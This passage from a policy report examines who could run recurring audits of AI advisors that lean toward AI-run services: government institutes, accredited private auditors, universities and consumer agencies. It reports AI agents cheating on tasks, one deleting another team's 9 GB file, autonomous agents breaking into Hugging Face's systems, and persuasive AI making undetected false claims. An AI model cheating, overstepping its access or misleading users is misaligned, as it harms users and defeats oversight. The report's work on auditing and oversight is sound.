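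The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, who picked the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 top prize. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them study the AI's technique, but the AI still moved opinion 4.1 points more than they did.

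The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under those limits, compared with about 37 without them.

The results on accuracy matter most for an audit. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to the share of false claims they heard. If users can't tell when the facts behind a recommendation are wrong, their complaints won't reveal a lean, so somebody has to test for it.

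The effects on opinion faded, as the effects on donations had. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

This study measured ability, because the researchers told the models to persuade. A lean is a propensity, meaning something a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to persuade. The institute's own trial of personal advice, by Luettgau and colleagues, was closer in subject, but it measured whether people followed the advice, not which options the advice favoured.

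### Skill, money and early access

Capacity shouldn't be an obstacle for either institute. The persuasion study involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. An audit would need about 13,800 responses per round (3 × 4,590) to detect a five-point change in each of three products, with no participants to recruit or pay. Even the US centre's $10 million would pay for a lot of auditing at that scale.

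The centre also has experience with secret tests, which developers can't train their models to pass. NIST reports that the centre used two benchmarks held back from developers, including one built by its own staff, to evaluate the later DeepSeek V4. It could keep a bank of advice questions private in the same way.

Early access to models, the institutes' best-known advantage, is less useful for auditing lean than for security work. Testers need to know before release if a model can help build a cyberweapon. But a lean does its harm gradually, over many conversations, and a model tested before release may lack the instructions and memory of the finished app. Still, an early warning would give the developer time to fix the problem before launch.

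Voluntary access also gives an institute a reason to be tactful, because it could lose early access to a company's next model if it publishes a damaging finding about the current one. A coalition of advocacy groups made a broader complaint in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups wrote that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory.

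A publicly funded institute collects no fee from the company it audits. Still, OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, according to ABC News. OpenAI may want competent testers, but a centre that needs the largest companies it tests to lobby for it is less independent than its public funding suggests.

### Testing across borders

Institutes can also share the work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024, brought together bodies from nine countries and the European Union. One of its joint exercises tested two models in ten languages for problems such as leaking private data and helping with crimes. The same arrangement would suit a lean audit, because Kimi's score depended so much on language. Each member could write and check the questions in its own languages.

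A shared audit would also be harder for one government to suppress, if every member had the right to publish the full results. The UK and US institutes have jointly tested Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, for hacking ability, and NIST reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. That test was politically easier because neither government had a domestic company to protect. A joint finding against ChatGPT or Gemini would strain the partnership much more, because US companies make both.

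### Ministers and their interests

The US centre's recent history gives little reason to trust its independence. A new director appointed in April 2026 lasted only days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now filling in. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress was asking why, according to ABC News.

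The White House has also become more involved in the centre's work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy chief, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

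Critics fear that the government could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Both could be right. The accounts of the new reporting lines come from unnamed officials, but the halt in publication is publicly documented. The halt is also the more serious problem for a recurring audit.

In the UK, the main worry is the institute's focus on security. When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The emphasis on security has lasted. In October 2026, the institute joined the National Cyber Security Centre in issuing the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

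Yet the studies of persuasion and personal advice both appeared after the name change, so the focus hasn't stopped researchers from examining how AI influences ordinary users. The institute could reasonably treat a lean audit as more of the same research, though a minister could as reasonably call it work on bias and tell the institute to stop.

Both governments also want their countries to use more AI. The UK announced the 2025 name change under a headline about unleashing growth. In October 2026 Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, to coordinate efforts to keep the US ahead in AI. Neither institute has yet published a finding that chatbots oversell AI, so there is no record of how a government would respond to such a finding.

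### Bills that would add powers

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has the legal authority to crash-test cars, publish the data and set national safety standards. CAISI can also run tests, but it can't set binding standards.

Several proposals in Congress would strengthen the centre or give other federal bodies a role, though none is law yet. The mildest is the Future of AI Innovation Act, reintroduced in the Senate in February 2026. According to Senator Young's office (2026), the bill would have the centre develop voluntary guidelines, benchmarks and evaluations, and help companies and consumers understand AI tools. A test for lean could fit that description, but developers would be free to ignore the result.

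A tougher draft bill from House members, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would write the centre into law. The centre would license private auditors, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Violations would cost $1 million each, according to the Washington Examiner. The auditors would check whether developers met their transparency duties and look for critical safety incidents, but a ten-point lean in advice about benefits software would hardly count as such an incident. In July, Obernolte (2026) proposed federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy the most advanced models in a second bill, the *FRONTIER Act*.

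Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A duty of care might cover advice that costs users money, depending on how Congress defined it. Blocking a release over a ten-point lean would be grossly disproportionate. The draft would also override state AI laws, so it could remove other means of enforcement.

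Other senators would divide the work differently. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). A bill from Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford would have the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, enforce disclosure rules (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026).

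The proposal closest to a rule against leans came from Senator Mark Warner in July. It would let trusted AI agents, which carry out tasks for people online, use major platforms if they act in their users' best interests. Senator Warner's office (2026) says NIST would write the technical standards and the Federal Trade Commission would keep a register of trusted agents. An agent that favours AI-run services over equally good alternatives, whatever its user wants, would have trouble meeting that condition. NIST could add the label-swap test to the standards, but a chatbot that only gives advice might never need to register.

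## Could accredited private auditors run them?

Private firms could run the benefits-office test on the same public products a government institute would use, and they wouldn't need a minister's approval to publish. But no authority seems to accredit anyone to audit AI advice. The laws that are starting to create work for AI auditors deal with developers' plans for preventing catastrophes, so they wouldn't cover a ten-point lean.

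### What accreditation would certify

Accreditation lets people who can't judge an auditor's work rely on a body that can. In laboratory testing, an accrediting body checks a laboratory's staff, impartiality and methods against a published standard, usually ISO/IEC 17025, and later checks them again. A laboratory that no longer meets the standard can lose its accreditation, along with any customers who are legally required to use an accredited laboratory.

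A newer standard of this sort, ISO/IEC 42006, covers firms that certify how companies manage their AI systems. A firm could meet it without measuring a chatbot's recommendations. An accrediting body for lean audits would have to check other skills, such as matching two options fairly and calculating a margin of error. It could also rerun a sample of the auditor's questions itself, since the products are public.

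Accreditation would vouch only for the auditor. It wouldn't settle whether a ten-point lean is too much.

### A plan for auditing the leading developers

The most detailed plan for private AI auditing is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). It proposes that outside auditors verify what leading developers claim about safety and security, and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, including training processes and governance records. Some contributors work at organisations that already evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain from a bigger market for audits. The paper's case for outside auditors is still good, because a developer that judges its own model is also under pressure to release it on time.

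The plan grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor has to take on trust. AAL-1 matches the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's claims and looks at risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced ones. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

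They also want findings to expire. An audit's conclusions can become misleading within days, so each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters, such as company governance, in depth. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the model's behaviour continuously between reviews.

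This would suit a lean audit well. The 60% finding would lapse when the developer replaced the model, and the new release would trigger another full round of questions.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to keep the auditors honest. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the US. The government would give final approval to its standards, and a bad auditor could lose its accreditation. The accreditation scheme would have tiers and specialist endorsements. Advice could be one of the specialities, since measuring a lean takes very different skills from checking whether a model could be stolen.

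### Would a lean count as a risk?

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. They don't list leans as an example, but a lean could count as unintended behaviour or as an emergent social phenomenon.

Unintended behaviour covers errors that harm users because a system pursues the wrong goal or performs unreliably, such as when a benefits manager buys worse software on a leaning advisor's recommendation. The social category would better describe the combined effect of many such purchases, for instance if most benefits offices automated at once and lost the staff who knew how to do the work. Unintended behaviour is the more practical category because an auditor can measure the individual error with matched options in a few days. Measuring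 the combined effect would take years of data on what the offices did, and the auditor would then have to separate the advisor's influence from the effect of falling software prices.

But it wouldn't cover every lean. If a developer instructed its model to favour AI products, the behaviour would be intended, and "misuse" seems meant for people such as hackers. The plan has auditors verify companies' claims in every category, so an auditor could still catch the developer in a false claim, but only if the developer had claimed to be neutral.

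The plan also excludes companies that build on another company's model without significantly extending it. Suppose a careers website gives a model from OpenAI or Anthropic a hidden instruction to recommend AI courses. An audit of the model's developer would miss that instruction. Brundage and colleagues expect separate assessments of particular products and sectors to cover such cases.

The assurance level needed depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor can show that an advisor leans without any confidential information, so the basic test wouldn't qualify as an audit under the plan's definition. AAL-1 would probably be enough to learn the likely cause, if the developer shared its system prompt and explained how it trained the model. If the auditor had reason to doubt the explanation, it would need AAL-2, with access to the training records.

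Deception is also less of a problem here than in most safety audits. A developer could try to recognise the auditor's account and give it neutral answers, but the auditor could ask some of its questions through ordinary accounts registered to people the developer doesn't know. This would protect the measurement, though the developer could still be deceptive in its explanation.

Some researchers think this auditing is premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could verify, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) similarly argues in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* that AI assessments in general often fail to measure what the assessors intended.

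An AI advisor's lean is easier to measure than a plan to seize control, because auditors can observe which of two matched options the advisor chooses, while such a plan might show up only once. Cotra's point about claims still applies to any developer that hasn't promised neutral advice.

### Three legal routes

Illinois has the first US state law requiring developers to hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 7, 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect in January 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

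Two identically worded bills, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) and the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), would add a yearly outside check to the RAISE Act, the state's existing law on frontier developers. The federal discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan would create "independent verification organizations", which Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes in some detail. Obernolte's July bill, whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation", is more recent than that draft.

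| | Illinois law | New York bills | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recognises the auditor | No one; the developer must choose a competent third party | A state office, with accreditation compulsory from 2029 | CAISI, the federal testing centre, by licence |
| How an auditor loses recognition | Not applicable | The office must write the rules by July 2028 | Material failure of independence, obsolete methods or non-compliance |
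| Who hires the auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the law's duties on catastrophic risk | Compliance with the developer's own safety framework | Compliance, and whether the framework is good enough |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly | At least twice a year |
| Who hears of a bad result | The public, the state's emergency agency and its attorney general | The public, with the full report open to state inspection | CAISI, plus state attorneys general who opt in |
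| Maximum penalty for violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million a day |

None of the three would cover ordinary advice. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed seven weeks before the governor signed the law, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Leaning advice could conceivably cost the country's benefits offices more than $1 billion, but the loss would be spread across thousands of separate purchases and would involve no weapon, crime or evasion of control.

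The federal draft would go further than the Illinois law by letting auditors judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, so a developer could not pass by faithfully following a weak plan. But auditors would again be judging how well the framework reduces catastrophic risk.

The New York bills may give private auditors a limited way to check for lean. A verifier would report any failure to comply with the developer's framework, and the clause doesn't limit this to particular promises. If a framework promised neutral advice, the verifier would seemingly have to check whether the developer kept that promise. But no developer would have to make one, and a lawyer could argue that the RAISE Act's frameworks are only about catastrophes.

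Lawmakers can require audits for biased decisions. New York City already requires yearly bias audits of some automated hiring tools, though not of advisors that recommend careers or software.

Even for the risks they cover, the state audits would have limited force. The Illinois amendment requires the auditor to describe any material deviation and recommend improvements, but the audit clause sets no deadline for the developer to make them. Enforcement would require the attorney general to bring a case, and the largest penalty, $3 million, is at most 0.6% of the annual revenue of any company the duty covers.

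A published finding can still hurt a developer. The law firm Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and serve as evidence in investigations or lawsuits. A finding that an AI advisor leans could be used the same way if another law made that lean unlawful.

In Illinois, the developer publishes the summary of the audit and decides, within limits, what to redact. Under the New York bills, the verifier would publish its own summary within 60 days, and the state could read the full report. The New York arrangement is better for a lean audit, because a developer might bury a ten-point lean in a paragraph about generally balanced advice.

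### A private tracker already in use

One private company already tests new models, without waiting for any of these laws. On December 1, 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on its safety tests, with 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. The company tests each new release, publishes every result and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. By launch it had results for Gemini 4 Neon, which Google had released less than two weeks before.

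Its test of cheating comes closest to the method a lean audit would need. Testers give an AI agent an ordinary task and check whether it does the job or takes an improper shortcut. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was still using. The test has 25 scenarios across 11 environments, and each variant runs five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

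Among 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Nobody asked the agents to cheat, so this kind of cheating is a propensity, like a lean. The tracker shows that a private company can measure a propensity across competing products and publish unflattering results about some of the largest developers.

The benchmarks also cover flattery of users, manipulative design and, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports, ideological bias. A test for pro-AI advice would be easy to add, but it would need many more questions. Twenty-five scenarios are plenty to distinguish 0.8% from 62.8%. With 25 benefits-office questions, a measured rate of 60% would have a margin of error of up to 19 points, so the auditor couldn't tell it from a neutral 50%.

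No law requires anyone to respond to these scores. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Google released Neon before the tracker went public, so the published ranking can't explain the difference. Customers may eventually put some pressure on developers. A company choosing an agent to manage its files has an obvious reason to avoid one that cheats in most runs, but a benefits manager has less reason to look for an advisor with a smaller lean, because each recommendation looks sensible on its own.

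Gray Swan also has a commercial interest to manage, because it markets testing to the kind of company it ranks, on a sales page titled *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. It has an independence policy, but outsiders can't fully check the rankings because Gray Swan keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train on them. An auditor of auditors could inspect the questions in confidence and rerun some of them.

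### Who pays the auditor

The main objection to private auditing is that the audited company usually pays for it. The Illinois law and the New York bills both address the crudest version of this problem by forbidding developers to make the fee depend on the result and barring auditors with a financial stake in the developer.

But they leave the developer free to hire someone else next year. Suppose an auditor charges $200,000 a year and hopes to keep a client for five years. A damaging finding in the first year puts the remaining $800,000 at risk, even though the first year's fee didn't depend on the findings. A developer could also interview several firms and choose the one with the gentlest methods.

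An auditor could please a client without falsifying anything. It could run the whole test through the programming interface, where Lehr and colleagues found almost none of the self-preference they had measured in the ChatGPT app. It could also ask too few questions to detect a lean, then report "no statistically significant lean". Both reports would be true, and few readers would notice what the tests had missed.

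Outside evaluation today gives developers even more control than these laws would. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the field's independence. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

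Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable firm. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they audit. A developer would gain less by switching firms if the accrediting body set a standard method for lean audits, including a minimum number of questions and a test in the consumer app.

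An auditor who hopes for a job at OpenAI may go easy on the company, however the fee is arranged. A cooling-off period before such moves addresses this. Brundage and colleagues favour one for moves in both directions, and the New York bills would let the state impose one on verifiers' employees who want to join a developer. A waiting period would also shrink the supply of auditors, in a field where people with the right skills are scarce and developers can offer high salaries. It would not reduce the auditing firm's incentive to keep its client.

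If a regulator assigned the auditing firm, the developer couldn't shop for a lenient one or threaten to switch firms. But political pressure could then shift from the auditor to the regulator, and the US testing centre's recent troubles show that this is plausible. Drawing firms by lot from an accredited list would avoid most of the problem, provided that the list was long enough and ministers couldn't easily remove firms from it.

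Pooled fees would complete the separation. Large developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their number of users, and the fund would pay the assigned auditor. Much of the system for collecting the money already exists. Cooley notes that Illinois and New York both charge large developers to help fund the administration of their laws, and the federal draft would let CAISI collect fees from developers and auditors. But none of the three routes would pay auditors from a pool or have a regulator assign them.

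The federal draft would also protect auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. That might draw more firms into the market, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful. The main deterrent to lenient audits would then have to be CAISI's power to revoke licences, which it would have to use against firms its own system depends on.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies, rather than having developers hire auditors. The model is federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. Permanent examiners would make sense for checking how a developer guards a dangerous model, but they would be an expensive way to test a chatbot's advice on benefits software. The framework's hazard levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, not advice.

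An auditor of catastrophic-risk plans needs internal access to the company, so the company is bound to have some say over the terms. The main lean test needs only an ordinary account, so a foundation, an insurer or a group of public employers could pay for it without the developer's permission. The auditor could still give the developer a fixed period to correct factual errors before publication.

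## Could university researchers run them through the models' public interfaces?

University researchers already produce most of the published evidence of leans. Like Trabelsi and colleagues, they usually query the models through the API, which takes no special permission from the developer. A university could run the benefits-office test this way, and the first round would cost little. The consumer app is harder to test because developers restrict automation there. Getting researchers to run later rounds would also be a problem, because academic careers give them little reason to repeat a test.

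### Measuring a lean from outside

More queries can partly make up for not seeing inside a model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated auditors with different levels of access to a model's internals, numbers of queries and computing power. When the auditors estimated the gap between a model's average scores for two groups, extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the internals did. The study used 1,650 small classifiers, which are far simpler than chatbots. But a label-swap test also measures a difference between two averages, so the API is probably good enough for it.

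The API is much less useful for catching a developer that cheats. In another task, the auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real answer or its answer to a different input, and access to the model's internals was decisive. If a developer sent neutral answers to a university's account, the university would need to compare them with answers that volunteers collect in the consumer app to catch it.

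Researchers need to test the app itself, because the API leaves out the app's system prompt, personalisation and memory. Tests through the API can miss a bias, as they did for Lehr and colleagues. Ordinary API customers also can't test a model before its release, and they lose access to it when the developer withdraws it, so a university should save every answer it collects.

Researchers who work inside a company may have to accept its conditions. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance, and the researchers couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. A university that tests a product from outside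 can choose its own questions, though it learns less about causes.

### What one round would cost

Developers bill API customers by the token, which is a word or part of one. Prices vary by model and change often, so suppose a developer charges $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output. With 300 tokens in each question and 500 in each answer, the 4,590 responses needed to detect a fall from 60% to 55% would cost:

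4,590 × (300 × $5 + 500 × $25) / 1,000,000 ≈ $64

A model that reasons before it answers costs more, because developers usually bill for the reasoning too. With another 3,000 tokens of reasoning per question, the cost rises to about $410 per product, or $1,230 for three. Even at ten times these prices, many university departments could afford a round.

Staff time would cost far more. The round needs about 918 different questions. If matching the options and checking the wording takes an hour per question, one person would need more than five months to prepare the set. Later rounds could reuse most of the questions. The smaller test in the consumer app would add about 19 hours per round for three products, with 385 choices per product at a minute each.

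### What the terms of use allow

Researchers can't easily automate those 19 hours. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, forbid users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output", and its *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban. A script that fed questions into the app would seem to break this rule, but a person typing them by hand would not. The terms also forbid users to share their login details, so an auditor who wants to blend in with ordinary customers can't borrow volunteers' accounts and would have to ask the volunteers to type the questions themselves.

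A separate business agreement covers the API. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement bars customers from extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services", which allows ordinary API queries. Customers own the answers they receive, which makes publication easier. Neither side may make public statements about their relationship without written permission, but this clause seems to be about marketing, so a paper that merely names the model it tested is unlikely to breach it.

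Looking for the cause of a lean is riskier. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, and a researcher who extracted ChatGPT's system prompt might break that rule. An archived version of Anthropic's business terms also bans reverse engineering.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and finds grey areas for research on emotions, deception and personal traits. Asking a model about benefits software involves none of these topics. But an experiment that gave real people slanted advice to see whether they followed it might conflict with Anthropic's rule against manipulative techniques.

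Davidson and colleagues also note that companies change their terms at irregular intervals, so auditors who regularly test several products would have to check the terms before every round. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would explicitly permit genuine research with ethical oversight. The addendum would most help studies of how people respond to a lean, since researchers can already measure the lean itself through the API.

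### Free credits from the company under test

Developers also give some researchers free access. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* offers up to $1,000 in API credits, enough for two rounds on OpenAI's model at the hypothetical prices above, even with reasoning on. But OpenAI reviews applications only once a quarter and takes another four to six weeks to issue the credits. A researcher who just missed a review could wait about four months, and the model might change in that time.

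The credits expire after a year. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers who need more must apply again, and the company considers whether each proposal fits its research priorities. A team that had just reported a ten-point lean in ChatGPT would be asking OpenAI to help pay for its next audit.

Other programmes suit this work less well. Anthropic's AI for Science credits are for scientific topics that the company considers high priority, and they don't cover the Claude web app or unreleased models. In July 2026 OpenAI announced free access to its advanced models for 100,000 academics through 2027, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). These accounts could help with the hand-run test, but they may give different advice from the free version that a school-leaver uses.

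Six of the ten access programmes examined in *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) didn't state how long access would last. An award also doesn't guarantee that a university will let its staff use it. Lavinda won a 25-seat workspace and asked the university's IT department for clearance, which its policy required even for free tools. Eighteen days later, the only response was an automated ticket. This was one request at one university, but a similar delay could make an auditor miss a new model's first weeks.

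Since the queries are cheap, a university would do better to pay for them itself than to rely on credits from the provider. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied who controlled the resources behind 12 African AI evaluation projects in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. They counted charitable grants as under the evaluators' control for the funded period, but provider credits as only partly under their control, because the provider could withdraw them. Teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the resources never achieved more than partial independence.

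### Protection from suspension and lawsuits

A university that pays for its own access still depends on the developer to keep its account open. OpenAI's consumer terms let it suspend anyone whose use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI", and the company could stretch those words to cover an embarrassing study. Its May 2025 business agreement allows suspension only for a legal requirement, a breach of the rules or a security emergency. An entry in OpenAI's FAQ directs researchers who think the company banned them because of their research to an appeal form. The entry gives no figures on how often this happens.

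A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) argues that such research needs more protection, because developers' terms let them close researchers' accounts without justification or even sue them. The paper found that OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its terms. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had added penalties for this kind of research. It also wrote in its terms that if a user's copyright violations cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

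Some companies already had safe harbours, but only for security research. These wouldn't protect an audit of an advisor's lean, because a tilt toward AI-run services isn't a security flaw.

Lean audits need less protection than red teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. Repeated requests for malware will probably set off a developer's automatic checks, while the benefits-office questions look like a manager's ordinary work. The greater danger is that a developer closes the researchers' account after they publish their finding, which would stop a recurring audit.

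### What Measure 3.5 of the EU Code promises

European rules come closest to providing a safe harbour. Measure 3.5 of the EU's Code of Practice, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to signatories, the developers that have signed the Code. It covers their models with systemic risk, the EU term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to:

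- the most capable version on the market, with regard to the risk in question;
- its chains of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, where these exist;
- the matching version with the fewest safety restrictions, and its chains of thought where available.

The less restricted version could help explain a lean. If the released model favoured AI-run services and the less restricted one did not, the safety training would be a likely cause.

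Signatories also may not train their models on the evaluators' questions or the resulting answers without permission. This would help a university keep its question bank out of training data.

The developers may not retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's published disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

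A delay of about six weeks would do little harm to most audits of lean. The developer might release a new model in the meantime and dismiss the finding as out of date, but the university could test the new model and publish both results.

The protection appears to cover only evaluators who receive access under the measure. An academic with an ordinary API account would still depend on what the terms of use allow. Signatories choose the evaluators and must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications, but it is unclear whether any signatory has published them.

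Who counts as independent is also unsettled. The Code rules out anyone with financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, which could exclude a laboratory that relies on credits from the developer. In June 2026 the European AI Office was still inviting experts to discuss independence and qualification requirements, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

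### Whether a lean audit would qualify

A signatory doesn't have to provide this access if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the same systemic risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out in 2025 or have passed a full risk assessment. The signatory must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

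The new model qualifies if three conditions hold. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The model's scores on relevant capability benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also have no other reason to expect a material increase in risk. The speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* calls the clause "pretty broad ranging".

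The exemption is a problem for a recurring audit because a model's lean can grow without any increase in capability. An update might raise the hypothetical advisor's lean from ten points to twenty while its benchmark scores stay the same. If the developer didn't know about the change, it could treat the update as similarly safe and wouldn't have to admit the outside evaluators who might have discovered it.

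Even without the exemption, a university would have a weak claim to access. The measure exists to help developers monitor systemic risks, and the closest risk on the Code's list is harmful manipulation, which involves the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs. An unplanned ten-point tilt toward software doesn't fit that description well. But the Code lists supporting academic study of a model's propensities as an example of monitoring, so a signatory could choose to admit the researchers. They would have a better chance if they proposed a broader study of manipulation that included the lean test.

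Access under Measure 3.5 would also be limited to versions of the model, so researchers would still need volunteers to find out what the consumer app recommends.

### Rights to data under the Digital Services Act

Researchers also can't see how many people asked for a particular kind of advice or what the app told them. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. In January 2026, Davidson and colleagues considered it unclear whether the law covered language models. The case for coverage would be stronger for a chatbot built into a platform or search engine that the law already covers than for a separate app.

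If the law did apply, researchers could ask for counts of career or automation questions and a sample of the answers, with personal details removed. They could then estimate how many people a ten-point lean had affected. The request would still have to concern a systemic risk in the EU, so the law might not cover a lean in advice about benefits software even if it covered the chatbot.

### Keeping an audit going

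Academics sometimes repeat their own tests, as Bo and colleagues did with newer models, but that rerun became part of the same paper. A separate paper reporting that a lean had moved from 60% to 58% would be hard to publish in a journal, and few young researchers could build a career on a series of such papers. Grants also end, and the doctoral student who understands the code eventually graduates.

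Universities can keep a measurement going when someone has the job of repeating it. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run the General Social Survey since 1972, largely with money from the US National Science Foundation. NORC repeats many of the same questions in each round, and thousands of researchers use the data, so a new round is valuable even when the answers barely change. In AI, a Stanford-led team has published several editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what developers disclose about their models, not the advice the models give. The index has a much shorter history than the survey.

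An audit of AI advisors' lean would probably need a similar arrangement, with a permanent research centre, a salaried engineer and a public grant that pays for repeating the audit. A shared archive of the answers would give other academics a reason to support the audit, since they could use the data in their own papers.

Researchers could still lose access. Davidson and colleagues note that social media companies have cut back researchers' access to their data, started charging for it or removed it. AI developers are less likely to close their APIs, because they sell access to them, but they could forbid audits in their terms of service.

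Several universities could share the audit so that it didn't depend on one account or one grant, but each would need to be able to run the full test. In a 2025 joint exercise between government institutes, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the UK led the testing. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself. A university in a similar role, supplying only questions in its own language, couldn't continue the audit if the lead university lost its funding.

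## Could consumer-protection agencies run them and enforce the results?

Consumer-protection agencies have more power than a university, which can publish a finding of a ten-point lean but can't make the developer explain or correct it. They can order a company to hand over documents, and they can take legal action if it misleads its customers. But no consumer law forbids leaning advice as such, so an agency would have to show that the lean was deceptive or unfair. How hard that would be depends mostly on what the advisor favours and what its developer has promised.

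### Deception and unfairness in US law

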